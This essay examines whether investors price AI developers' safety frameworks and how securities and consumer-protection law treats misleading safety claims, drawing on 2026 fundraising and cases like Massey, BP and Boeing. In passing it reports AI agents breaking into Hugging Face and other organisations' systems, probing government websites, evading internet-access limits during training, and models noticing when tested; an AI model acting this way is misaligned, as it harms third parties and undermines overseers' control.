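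One difficulty is that a safety framework's effect on the share price may be too small to detect among other price movements. If, to use invented figures, a real framework cut the chance of a ruinous incident from 2% to 1% a year, and such an incident would halve the company's value, the framework would be worth about 0.5% of that value each year, or roughly 5% over ten years. On an $83 share that is about $4. The price rose by $28.50 between the evening of November 18 and the first trade, with no news about safety that could explain it.

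The framework makes a scandal less likely, which raises the value of the shares, but it may also delay profitable models, which would lower it. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, the share price would be about the same with a good framework as with none, even if every investor had studied it.

Investors also have no financial reason to pay for protection against human extinction. Mowshowitz makes this point by noting that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Cash would be useless then too, so a buyer who puts the risk of extinction at 20% could sensibly pay the same $83 as a buyer who puts it at zero. Smaller catastrophes should affect the price, but shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion and its model helped to cause $10 trillion of damage, at least $8 trillion of that would fall on other people.

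The earlier private valuations are a little more informative because they fall on either side of the RSP rewrite. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped the pause pledge, and at $965 billion in May. Its run rate rose from $14 billion to $47 billion over the same period, so the multiple fell from about 27 times the run rate to about 21 times. Investors often pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger, because it becomes harder to keep growing at the same speed, so the drop may not be a penalty for the rewrite. The higher valuation appears to have come from revenue, and there is no sign in these figures that investors paid extra for a policy that made it easier to release new models.

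Bonds might in principle show investors' concern about safety better than shares do. Shareholders gain if a risky model succeeds, but bondholders get the same interest however well the company does, so they should care more about disasters. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields around 8.5%. That is a high rate for a company with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. But Anthropic also has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, and its business was tiny two years earlier. Either fact could explain the rate without any concern about safety.

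The listing does make it possible to test how investors react to future changes in the RSP. Economists often measure the effect of an announcement by comparing a share's movement that day with the whole market's. They could not do this for the February rewrite, because Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded, but they could do it for the next version if the company published it on a day with no other important news. The test would only detect a large reaction, however. If Anthropic's shares typically moved by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market (another invented figure), a reaction would have to be about 6% to stand out clearly. At a valuation of $2 trillion, investors would have to think the policy change was worth $120 billion.

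## How OpenAI and SpaceX raised money

Anthropic's share price alone is weak evidence of how investors value a safety framework, so this section looks at two developers with different safety records, OpenAI and SpaceX, which both raised money in 2026. OpenAI did so before and after the Hugging Face break-in. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought his AI developer xAI, and the failures of xAI's Grok models were public well before SpaceX sold shares in June. If investors pay for careful development, raising money should have been harder or more expensive for both companies.

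### OpenAI's incidents and its fundraising

The Hugging Face break-in happened between July 11 and 13, and by July 20 OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced the two-week training pause on August 18 and restarted its largest planned run on August 28. On September 3, two days after rating Astra Critical, it began releasing the model to selected customers.

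In another incident on September 20, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to a series of summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

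OpenAI was raising money for much of this time:

| 2026 | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March | | $122bn raised at a valuation of $852bn |
| June | | Confidential filing for a stock-market listing |
| July | Break-in at Hugging Face | |
| August 13 | | Reported run rate above $40bn |
| August 18 | Training pause announced | |
| September 1–3 | Astra rated Critical, then released to selected customers | |
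| September 20–25 | Agent evades internet limits; wider pause | |
| September 28 | Report that GPT-6.1 Astra is shelved | |
| September 29–30 | | Run rate near $70bn and talks at about $1.4tn, both from unnamed sources |
| November 6 | | First $11bn of a new round at $1.25tn, from unnamed sources |

The highest valuation of the year, a US$1.4 trillion target for OpenAI, appeared in the press within two days of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that OpenAI had earlier considered a round at US$1.2 trillion. Bloomberg's sources stressed that the talks were at an early stage, and they may have had reasons to mention a high number.

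The final terms were less generous. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion, but by November it was seeking $15 billion to $20 billion at a valuation about a tenth lower, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Nairametrics attributes the cut to a reassessment of investors' appetite and to doubts about how long companies can keep spending so much on AI infrastructure. It doesn't mention the break-in or the pauses. Worries about safety may have contributed to the weaker appetite, but the $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47% higher than the one in March.

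OpenAI's revenue also seems to have grown quickly during the pauses. If both reports are right, the run rate rose by about 75% in under seven weeks, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Much of the increase probably came from Astra. The pauses mainly affected models that customers couldn't buy yet, so any lost revenue would come later. A model that crosses a trigger level also tends to be unusually capable, which makes people want to use it. OpenAI's first Critical model may therefore have made the company more attractive to investors, even though the rating means the model is more dangerous.

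### What OpenAI's investors asked for

OpenAI's descriptions of its Preparedness Framework to investors are not public. Private investors usually read a company's documents under a promise of confidentiality. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June (The Paypers, *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*, 2026) but later pushed the listing back. A listing would have required a public prospectus, in which OpenAI would have had to decide how to describe the break-in, the pauses and the framework.

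Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted to "get our feet under us" before a listing. He could have meant safety, or just as easily the company's finances.

Neither Nairametrics nor The Paypers mentions an investor that asked for changes to the framework. The only special condition they report is one The Paypers attributes to CNBC: investors from the United Arab Emirates might pair their money with an agreement to supply OpenAI with computing capacity in that country.

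OpenAI's biggest investors also had reasons not to press for caution. By February, Amazon had committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, about 90% of the $122 billion round that closed in March. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use and Amazon rents out computing power, so both would lose business if developers trained fewer models. Both companies know about safety frameworks, since METR lists one for each of them. Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it gains whether customers prefer Anthropic or OpenAI and has less need to work out which is more careful.

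By November OpenAI was also working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and small investors. These investors probably know the least about trigger levels and have the least influence over the terms. The investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price, which took part in the first close, are better placed to ask questions, but any questions they asked remained private.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

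SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026, and gave it Grok and the social network X. SpaceX warned in its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation and images of people made without their consent. It disclosed that authorities in the United States and elsewhere were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. It was also facing lawsuits and had already lost access to some markets because of regulators.

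Investors had plenty of time to consider the warning about losing markets, which Reuters had reported in April in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about these images. That is a lot of money for an avoidable product failure, but only 0.7% of what SpaceX went on to raise.

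Sexual images made without consent are a serious harm, but safety frameworks largely don't cover them or content like Grok's antisemitic posts. SpaceX said much less about catastrophic risks. Its risk factor on harmful output from Grok covers false and defamatory content, bias, cyberattacks and threats to people's safety. It doesn't discuss losing control of a model, which is one of the two main categories in xAI's framework.

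SpaceX does not mention that framework, or what xAI had promised to do under safety rules, in its passages on AI regulation, harmful output or competition. It says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "may impose requirements" on developers, although xAI had published a framework to comply with SB 53 five months earlier. It also warns that AI laws could delay new systems or force it to drop Grok's less restrained modes.

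SpaceX warned that people might be slower to adopt its AI products if it failed to address concerns about responsible use. This is close to Anthropic's warning about its reputation, but SpaceX's sales pitch was very different. It told investors that Grok gives "minimally censored" answers and has truth-seeking as its core objective. Some customers want that, and a stricter filter would make the product worse for them. SpaceX also listed what AI companies compete on, including price, performance, customer experience and the ability to deploy computing power, but did not list safety.

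### xAI's safety framework

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover the Grok that people were using. xAI promised an update within three months but took six. In the August version, xAI set out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage malicious use and loss of control. A company that says it may use a threshold has not promised to do anything when a model crosses it.

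By December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI had a new version of its safety policy, which it said complied with the law and covered catastrophic risk as the law defines it. xAI replaced that version on June 30, 2026, eighteen days after SpaceX shares began trading, so anyone who had read the policy before buying shares in the first days of trading had read a version that was soon out of date. The replacement (xAI, 2026) begins by describing AI "built with rigorous safety and security at every stage of development".

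The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got the best overall grade, and OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. The index came out in July, after the SpaceX listing, so people who bought shares at the listing could not have known about xAI's new grade. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, which shows that a high score does not rule out an accident.

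### Rockets and chatbots

SpaceX raised $75 billion on June 11 by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.77 trillion, a record for a new listing (Reuters, 2026). The shares rose 19% on their first day of trading, to $160.95 (Michigan Public, 2026).

This is poor evidence of what investors think of xAI, because most of them were also buying a stake in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. In 2025 Starlink, the satellite internet service, and SpaceX's other connectivity products made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the space business lost $0.7 billion and the AI business lost $6.4 billion. Investors could have wanted the shares for Starlink even if they thought Grok was worthless.

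AI was still a large part of what SpaceX offered investors. The company called AI computing its next trillion-dollar market and planned to put data centres in orbit. It also rents computing power to others, including Anthropic, so some of its AI revenue doesn't depend on Grok. If Grok made up a tenth of the company's value and investors marked Grok down by 5% for its safety record (both figures are invented), the share price would have been about 68 cents lower. That is small compared with the shares' rise of almost $26 in a day.

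The rocket business suggests what would make investors care about safety. SpaceX lists launch reliability first among the things launch companies compete on, and warns that repeated failures could damage its reputation, make it harder to win new business and raise its customers' insurance costs. Customers can see when a rocket blows up, whereas they cannot easily judge protection from catastrophic AI misuse, even after buying the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration can also ground a rocket after an accident until it is satisfied that the cause does not affect public safety, and the company cannot rewrite that rule. SpaceX told investors that Starship, its largest rocket, had been grounded this way after several test flights, including one in May 2026.

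No regulator does this for Grok in the same way. Authorities can investigate Grok and block it in their own countries after something goes wrong, but SpaceX did not describe anyone who must approve a new model before its release.

### The people who did object

Campaigners tried to get SpaceX's investors to look at xAI's safety record before the listing. WIRED reported on a letter in May signed by groups including Encode AI, The Midas Project and Guidelight AI Standards, a new nonprofit co-founded by former OpenAI staff members Steven Adler and Page Hedley. The signatories argued that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors viewed the combined company. The groups WIRED named are nonprofits, not shareholders, so the letter is better evidence of what campaigners wanted than of what investors cared about.

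SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission after the listing. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, it objected that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of xAI's co-founders or Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". It also questioned whether SpaceX should have considered writing down the value of xAI. The complaint as reported was about money and disclosure, though staff departures can also matter a great deal for safety, since the people who leave may have run the tests.

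Shareholders could not have forced SpaceX to change xAI's framework, because Musk kept 82.4% of the votes after the listing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, a brief from Open MIC, which organises shareholders of technology companies, notes that no one but Musk could fire him. Anthropic's founders hold a much smaller majority of the votes, but it is still enough to decide an ordinary vote.

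The other listed companies that develop AI are an even weaker test of how investors react to safety policies. Shareholders in Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta are mostly investing in advertising, software and cloud computing. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index, but any effect on its share price would be very hard to detect. A shareholder proposal on AI risk could pass at Meta or Alphabet only with the support of the founders, who control most of the votes. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, but such proposals are usually only advisory, so a large vote might embarrass the board into publishing more without obliging it to do anything.

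### What the comparison supports

Investors put money into developers right across the range of safety records:

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Best overall grade | $65bn in May at $965bn, then a listing |
| OpenAI | First for risk assessment | $122bn in March, and $11bn of a new round by November |
| xAI | Seventh, failing grade | $20bn before joining SpaceX, which then raised $75bn |
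| DeepSeek (China) | Failing grade | Close to raising $12bn in October |

A poor safety record evidently does not prevent a developer from raising billions. The xAI round is clearer evidence of this than the SpaceX listing because it did not include a rocket business. Nairametrics reports that the round included $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain in February, the same month Ireland's data regulator opened a large inquiry into Grok. DeepSeek was close to its deal three months after it received a failing grade.

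A weaker safety reputation might still make raising money more expensive. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was about 18 times the annual revenue run rate reported in September. Anthropic was seeking between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion for its listing, according to CNBC, which is 22 to 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The gap could mean that investors prefer the developer with the better safety reputation. This is the strongest evidence for that view in either company's fundraising, but there are several other explanations. Publicly traded shares are usually worth more than shares in a private company, OpenAI depends more on consumers, and the two companies may count revenue differently. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems.

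The published valuation may also not reflect all the terms investors demanded. Private investors often negotiate a liquidation preference, which lets them recover their money before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. For example, a fund that invests $1 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion owns 0.08% of the company. If a disaster later forced a sale for $500 billion, the fund would get back its full $1 billion with the preference, but only $400 million with an ordinary stake. An investor worried by the Hugging Face break-in could have asked for this protection without changing the published valuation. Investors can also ask for a board seat, regular reports on incidents or extra shares if the company later lists at a lower price.

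None of the press reports on OpenAI's round mentions such terms, but companies seldom announce them. If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to describe its existing shareholders' rights in the prospectus. Outsiders could then check whether investors who came in after July got better protection than those who invested in March.

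## Legal liability for misleading safety statements

Investors who funded AI developers in 2026 seldom seem to have asked for changes to a safety framework, but they can sue if a developer sold them shares on safety claims that turn out to be false. Customers also have some legal protection. A developer that advertises its framework and then ignores it therefore takes a legal risk, and the size of that risk depends largely on how it words its claims.

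### What investors have to prove

Most shareholder suits in the United States rely on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. It covers press releases, speeches and web pages as well as official filings. An investor has to show four things:

1. The company made a false statement of fact, or a true one that misled people because it left something out.
2. The statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important when deciding whether to buy or sell.
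3. The company knew that the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it.
4. The investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume the reliance, because the price should reflect whatever the company has said in public.

Vague praise usually doesn't create legal liability, because courts expect investors to ignore it. Lawyers call it puffery. Broken promises are also hard to sue over, since the company may have intended to keep them when it made them.

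Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, a company that sells shares through a prospectus containing a material misstatement is liable for buyers' losses even if nobody there intended to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a prospectus may also mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be liable if its own testers had just reported the opposite and the prospectus left that out.

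Damages under Section 11 can be very large. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Moran. In a hypothetical case where its prospectus had misdescribed how it tests models and the shares were worth $50 when buyers sued, the buyers could recover up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day of trading would also get at most $33 a share, because Section 11 counts losses only from the offering price. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as weak sales, had caused part of the fall in the share price.

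A 1995 law gives companies some protection from liability for forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic can't use that protection for predictions in its prospectus, though an older rule developed by the courts can still protect forecasts that came with specific warnings. Forecasts it makes after the offering can qualify for the 1995 protection. Its safety claims probably carried the most legal risk at the time of the listing.

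### Massey Energy's injury rate

Massey Energy, a large American coal producer, had reason to advertise its safety after a 2006 fire killed two miners at one of its West Virginia mines and the company pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges. It then told investors that it put safety first and production second, and that a safe mine was a profitable one.

Massey also gave them its rate of injuries that kept miners from their normal work for at least a day. It reported 2.05 injuries per 200,000 hours worked for 2007, 1.93 for 2008 and 1.67 for 2009. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. That September, after a consultant found lapses in its reporting, Massey corrected the rates to 2.63, 2.52 and 2.33. The corrected rates were 28% to 40% higher and fell 11% from 2007 to 2009, rather than 19%.

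In 2012, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia let the shareholders' suit go ahead in *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*. The court reasoned that the injury rate mattered to investors partly because Massey kept bringing it up. It also allowed claims about more general statements, such as Massey's claim to be an industry leader in safety. Courts may often dismiss such statements as puffery, but Massey had tied safety to its profits, and investors could compare the statement with the company's record. Inspectors had cited its Upper Big Branch mine more than 500 times in 2009 alone.

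Massey argued that it had hidden nothing, because the regulator listed every violation on a public website. The judge would not accept this without examining the facts further. Information that corrects a misleading claim has to reach investors with enough force to counterbalance the claim, and investors could not have learned from the website about Massey's alleged practice of warning miners when inspectors arrived. An AI developer that boasts about its testing but mentions a skipped test only deep in a system card could face the same problem.

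The shareholders' suit against Massey Energy ended in a $265 million cash settlement, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), a page by their lawyers, Labaton. No court ruled that Massey had defrauded anyone. In 2015 a jury convicted its former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of misleading investors.

### BP's progress reports

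BP's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, made ten recommendations in January 2007, and for the next three years BP told investors it was carrying them out well. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and spilled more than four million barrels of oil. BP's shares in New York fell 48% in less than six weeks.

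The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2012) judged BP's statements by whether they could be measured. It dismissed claims based on general statements about "progress" on safety, quoting an earlier case that described such language as "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable". According to Mondaq, a claim based on BP's statement that its operating system "helps ensure that a rigorous approach to safe operations continues to be taken" also failed. But the judge let claims proceed over BP's statement that it was making good progress on the Baker panel's recommendations, because investors could check it against the list.

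The judge also allowed claims about BP's plan for oil spills. BP had written that it could recover about 491,721 barrels a day, more than four times the well's largest daily flow, yet it took 87 days to stop the leak. The plan also listed a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier.

A ruling at this stage only lets a case continue, and the investors' claims over BP's statements about safety progress did not do well afterwards. The judge refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Some of them would have bought the shares even if they had known about the danger, so no single method of calculating damages worked for everyone. The remaining class had bought shares after the explosion, when BP was understating how much oil was escaping. BP settled with them for $175 million, with final judgment in February 2017,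 according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. BP had already paid the SEC $525 million over the same understatement, so in these two cases its spill estimates cost it far more than three years of statements about its safety culture.

### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. According to Cooley PubCo (2022), Boeing's internal Safety Review Board reviewed the flight-control software involved, known as MCAS, the following month and concluded that it posed a safety issue. Boeing began redesigning the software, then issued a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

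About six weeks after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that the company had "followed exactly the steps in our design and certification processes". According to the SEC (2022), he already knew of information that called parts of the certification into question. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found a "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in the Securities Enforcement Empirical Database. It needed to show only that they had been careless, a lower bar than shareholders face under Rule 10b-5.

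The Boeing case is probably the closest precedent for a safety framework. The press release would look like a mere boast if Boeing had not had the board's finding on record. An AI developer that announces it followed its framework before a release makes much the same claim as Muilenburg did, and it would have a similar problem if its staff had recorded that a required test was unfinished. But the $200 million penalty was only about one day of Boeing's revenue that year, and no court ruled on the SEC's reasoning because Boeing settled.

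### Cigna and Goldman Sachs

Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, sent Cigna more than 75 violation notices. In January 2016 it stopped the company from enrolling new Medicare members. Cigna's shares fell by about 3% over four days, and investors sued.

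The investors who sued Cigna lost. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, that no reasonable investor would rely on Cigna's generic statements about compliance. He called the company's code of ethics "a textbook example of 'puffery'". Cigna had also stressed how complicated the rules were, which made its statements sound cautious rather than confident. Cabranes contrasted them with those of Jinkosolar, a solar-panel maker that had described its pollution equipment, environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day and a record free of penalties. The same court had allowed investors to sue over that description.

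Goldman Sachs had told its shareholders that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients an investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell by about 13% that day. Its shareholders argued that the earlier statements had kept the share price too high.

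Unlike Cigna's investors, Goldman Sachs's investors got past the first stage, and their case lasted more than a decade. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the bank's statements were when deciding whether they had affected its share price. In 2023 the Second Circuit ended the class action because the statements were too general to match the specific accusation closely enough. Investors could still have sued individually, but few lose enough to make that worthwhile.

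Courts do not always treat a company's code of conduct as puffery. Signet Jewelers told investors that it made employment decisions solely on merit and disciplined misconduct. In *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss claims based on Signet's code, even after the Cigna ruling. The lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that Signet settled for $240 million, though the suit also concerned its customer loans. General safety statements have failed in other suits against energy companies. In 2018 a judge dismissed a suit against the oil company Anadarko, though she let the investors revise their complaint. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action*, she found that all but one of the statements at issue were opinions or "corporate cheerleading".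 In a 2022 case against the coal company Peabody, only the claims about a particular mine fire survived.

| Company | What it told investors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Massey | An injury rate, and that it led its industry in safety | $265m settlement |
| BP | It was carrying out the Baker panel's recommendations | Judge let the claims proceed, but not as a class action |
| BP | How much oil was leaking | $175m to investors, $525m to the SEC |
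| Boeing | The plane was safe and it had followed its own process | $200m to the SEC |
| Cigna | It had policies and procedures for compliance | Dismissed |
| Goldman Sachs | It put clients first and managed conflicts of interest | Class broken up |
| Signet | It promoted on merit and disciplined misconduct | $240m settlement, which also covered other claims |

### Which AI safety statements are specific enough

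AI developers' policies contain statements like Massey's injury rate and statements like Cigna's code of ethics, sometimes on the same page. Anthropic writes in its RSP that its Risk Reports "will be published online", with some redactions, and anyone can check whether they are. It also writes that it will "aim to subject Risk Reports to review" by independent outsiders, which an investor could prove false only by showing that Anthropic had no such aim.

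Developers also publish figures. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports Anthropic's statement that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. If the true share were 2%, investors would have a claim much like the one about Massey's injury rate, provided a court thought the figure mattered to them. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% for the cost of monitoring its models can also be checked, but the company calls it an estimate, so an investor would probably have to show that it had no reasonable basis.

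xAI takes much less risk with its wording. A company that says it "may utilize" a threshold has not said anything false if it ignores the threshold. Its phrase "rigorous safety and security at every stage of development" is close to the BP sentence that failed in court. That could change if xAI published the phrase while its own staff were reporting that they had skipped a stage, since Boeing's boast became misleading in much the same way. Its owner, SpaceX, is now a listed company, so its shareholders could sue over statements that xAI makes on its website.

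Most of the safety statements reported from Anthropic's prospectus are warnings, which protect the company. Anthropic admits that its models may notice when they are being tested, which places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An investor who has read this cannot easily claim later that Anthropic presented its tests as reliable.

A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so, and in 2023 an appeals court in California let shareholders sue over the warning. Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake on hacking, because its prospectus cites the recent incidents with its agents.

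None of these rules would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It made the change publicly, eight months before the prospectus, and nobody has shown that the original promise was insincere. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while stepping back from its commitments. Nobel laureates and technology executives signed it, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Even if the criticism is fair, a company can weaken a policy without making the kind of false statement that securities law covers.

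### Honest policies or vaguer ones

The case that liability keeps developers honest is strongest for a prospectus, because the company is liable for honest mistakes as well as lies and so has a strong reason to check each sentence against its own records. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic could once talk about existential risk with few consequences, and that its warnings helped to set it apart from rivals, but that the same talk in a prospectus exposes it to legal claims. That is partly right, but warning about dangers carries little legal risk compared with claiming to have them under control.

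The opposing argument is that lawyers can delete a claim instead of making sure it is true. Few companies would spend billions on better tests to avoid a lawsuit when they could change "we will" to "we aim to". After the Cigna ruling, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2019) wrote that the court had "effectively offered companies guidance" on how to describe their compliance policies. Cigna had already left its claim about established policies and procedures out of its next annual report, and expanded its discussion of how hard the rules were to follow. Cabranes thought regulatory uncertainty was the likely reason, but the changes made the report legally safer for Cigna either way.

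The length of the warnings also fits this argument. In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw, Anthropic gave about 80 of 261 pages to risks and 48 to describing its business. SpaceX gave risks about 38 of its 277 pages. Anthropic's extra pages probably reflect both greater danger and more candour, but they also give it more legal protection.

The RSP doesn't fit either argument neatly. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, as the argument about vagueness would predict, though it gave competition as the reason. In the same rewrite it promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report contains new factual claims that investors can test, so Anthropic took on legal risk that a company concerned only with lawsuits would have avoided.

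In the earlier worked example, a real policy earned the seller $1m, and a hollow one earned $3.8m less $10m multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is 20%, the hollow policy earns $1.8m on average, more than the real one. If a seller exposed for making specific false claims must also pay investors $10m, the hollow policy loses $0.2m on average and the real one is better. But the seller can avoid the extra $10m by describing the hollow policy vaguely, which brings the profit back to $1.8m. The real policy is then more profitable only if vague wording reduces the premium by more than $0.8m. That requires buyers to notice the wording and pay less, which a purchasing department won't do if it asks only whether a framework exists.

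Investors' attention also matters in court, because a statement is material only if reasonable investors would care about it, and shareholders can recover money only if they lost some. If a journalist revealed that a developer had faked its tests for biological weapons, and the share price barely moved because no attack had happened, shareholders would have almost nothing to sue for. Massey and BP faced large claims because people had died and the shares had collapsed. The SEC can act without proving that anyone lost money, but it can also decide not to act.

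California's SB 53 fills some of these gaps. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies even if nobody lost money on shares. The law also requires a framework to cover certain subjects, including the thresholds the developer uses, which limits how vague it can be. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1m per violation. Anthropic can also meet the requirements through its separate compliance framework and word the RSP as it chooses.

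### False claims to customers

Customers cannot use securities law unless they also own shares. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act for them, because it can stop companies from deceiving consumers about something that matters to their choice. Small businesses and public bodies can count as consumers. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but customers cannot bring their own lawsuits under the FTC Act.

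The Federal Trade Commission has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deception. A safety framework is much like a privacy policy, since a company writes it, publishes it and can change it later. A company's first case usually ends with an order to stop, but fines for violating that order can be very large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

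Regulators have also punished false claims about AI, though so far mostly about what a product can do:

- In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they did not.
- In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had told investors that its software removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. People were in fact helping with the great majority of them.
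- In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand.

These claims were easy to disprove because investigators could count the orders that needed a human. Judging whether a developer's biology test drew out a model's full abilities would take expertise, and the developer could find experts to defend the test.

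An FTC case from November 2024 comes closer to safety. Evolv sold scanners to schools and said its AI could reliably detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC alleged this was untrue, and the settlement required Evolv to let some schools cancel contracts they would otherwise have had to keep. Evolv paid no fine, but losing customers is the penalty that matters most in the race to the top.

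The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A senior official said the probe was looking into "unfair or deceptive acts" and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). As of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks after confirming the probe, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that these covered security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials. The documents let investigators compare the companies' claims to customers with their internal records, which almost no customer can do.

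Eight states sued OpenAI separately on October 14. They accuse the company of misleading users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately, and one complaint also describes its "cyberhacking agents", according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The suits mostly concern children, dangerous medical advice and suicide, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI says it has built in protections for young users and will keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. If they win such orders, OpenAI would need evidence for its public claims about testing, or would have to make fewer of them.
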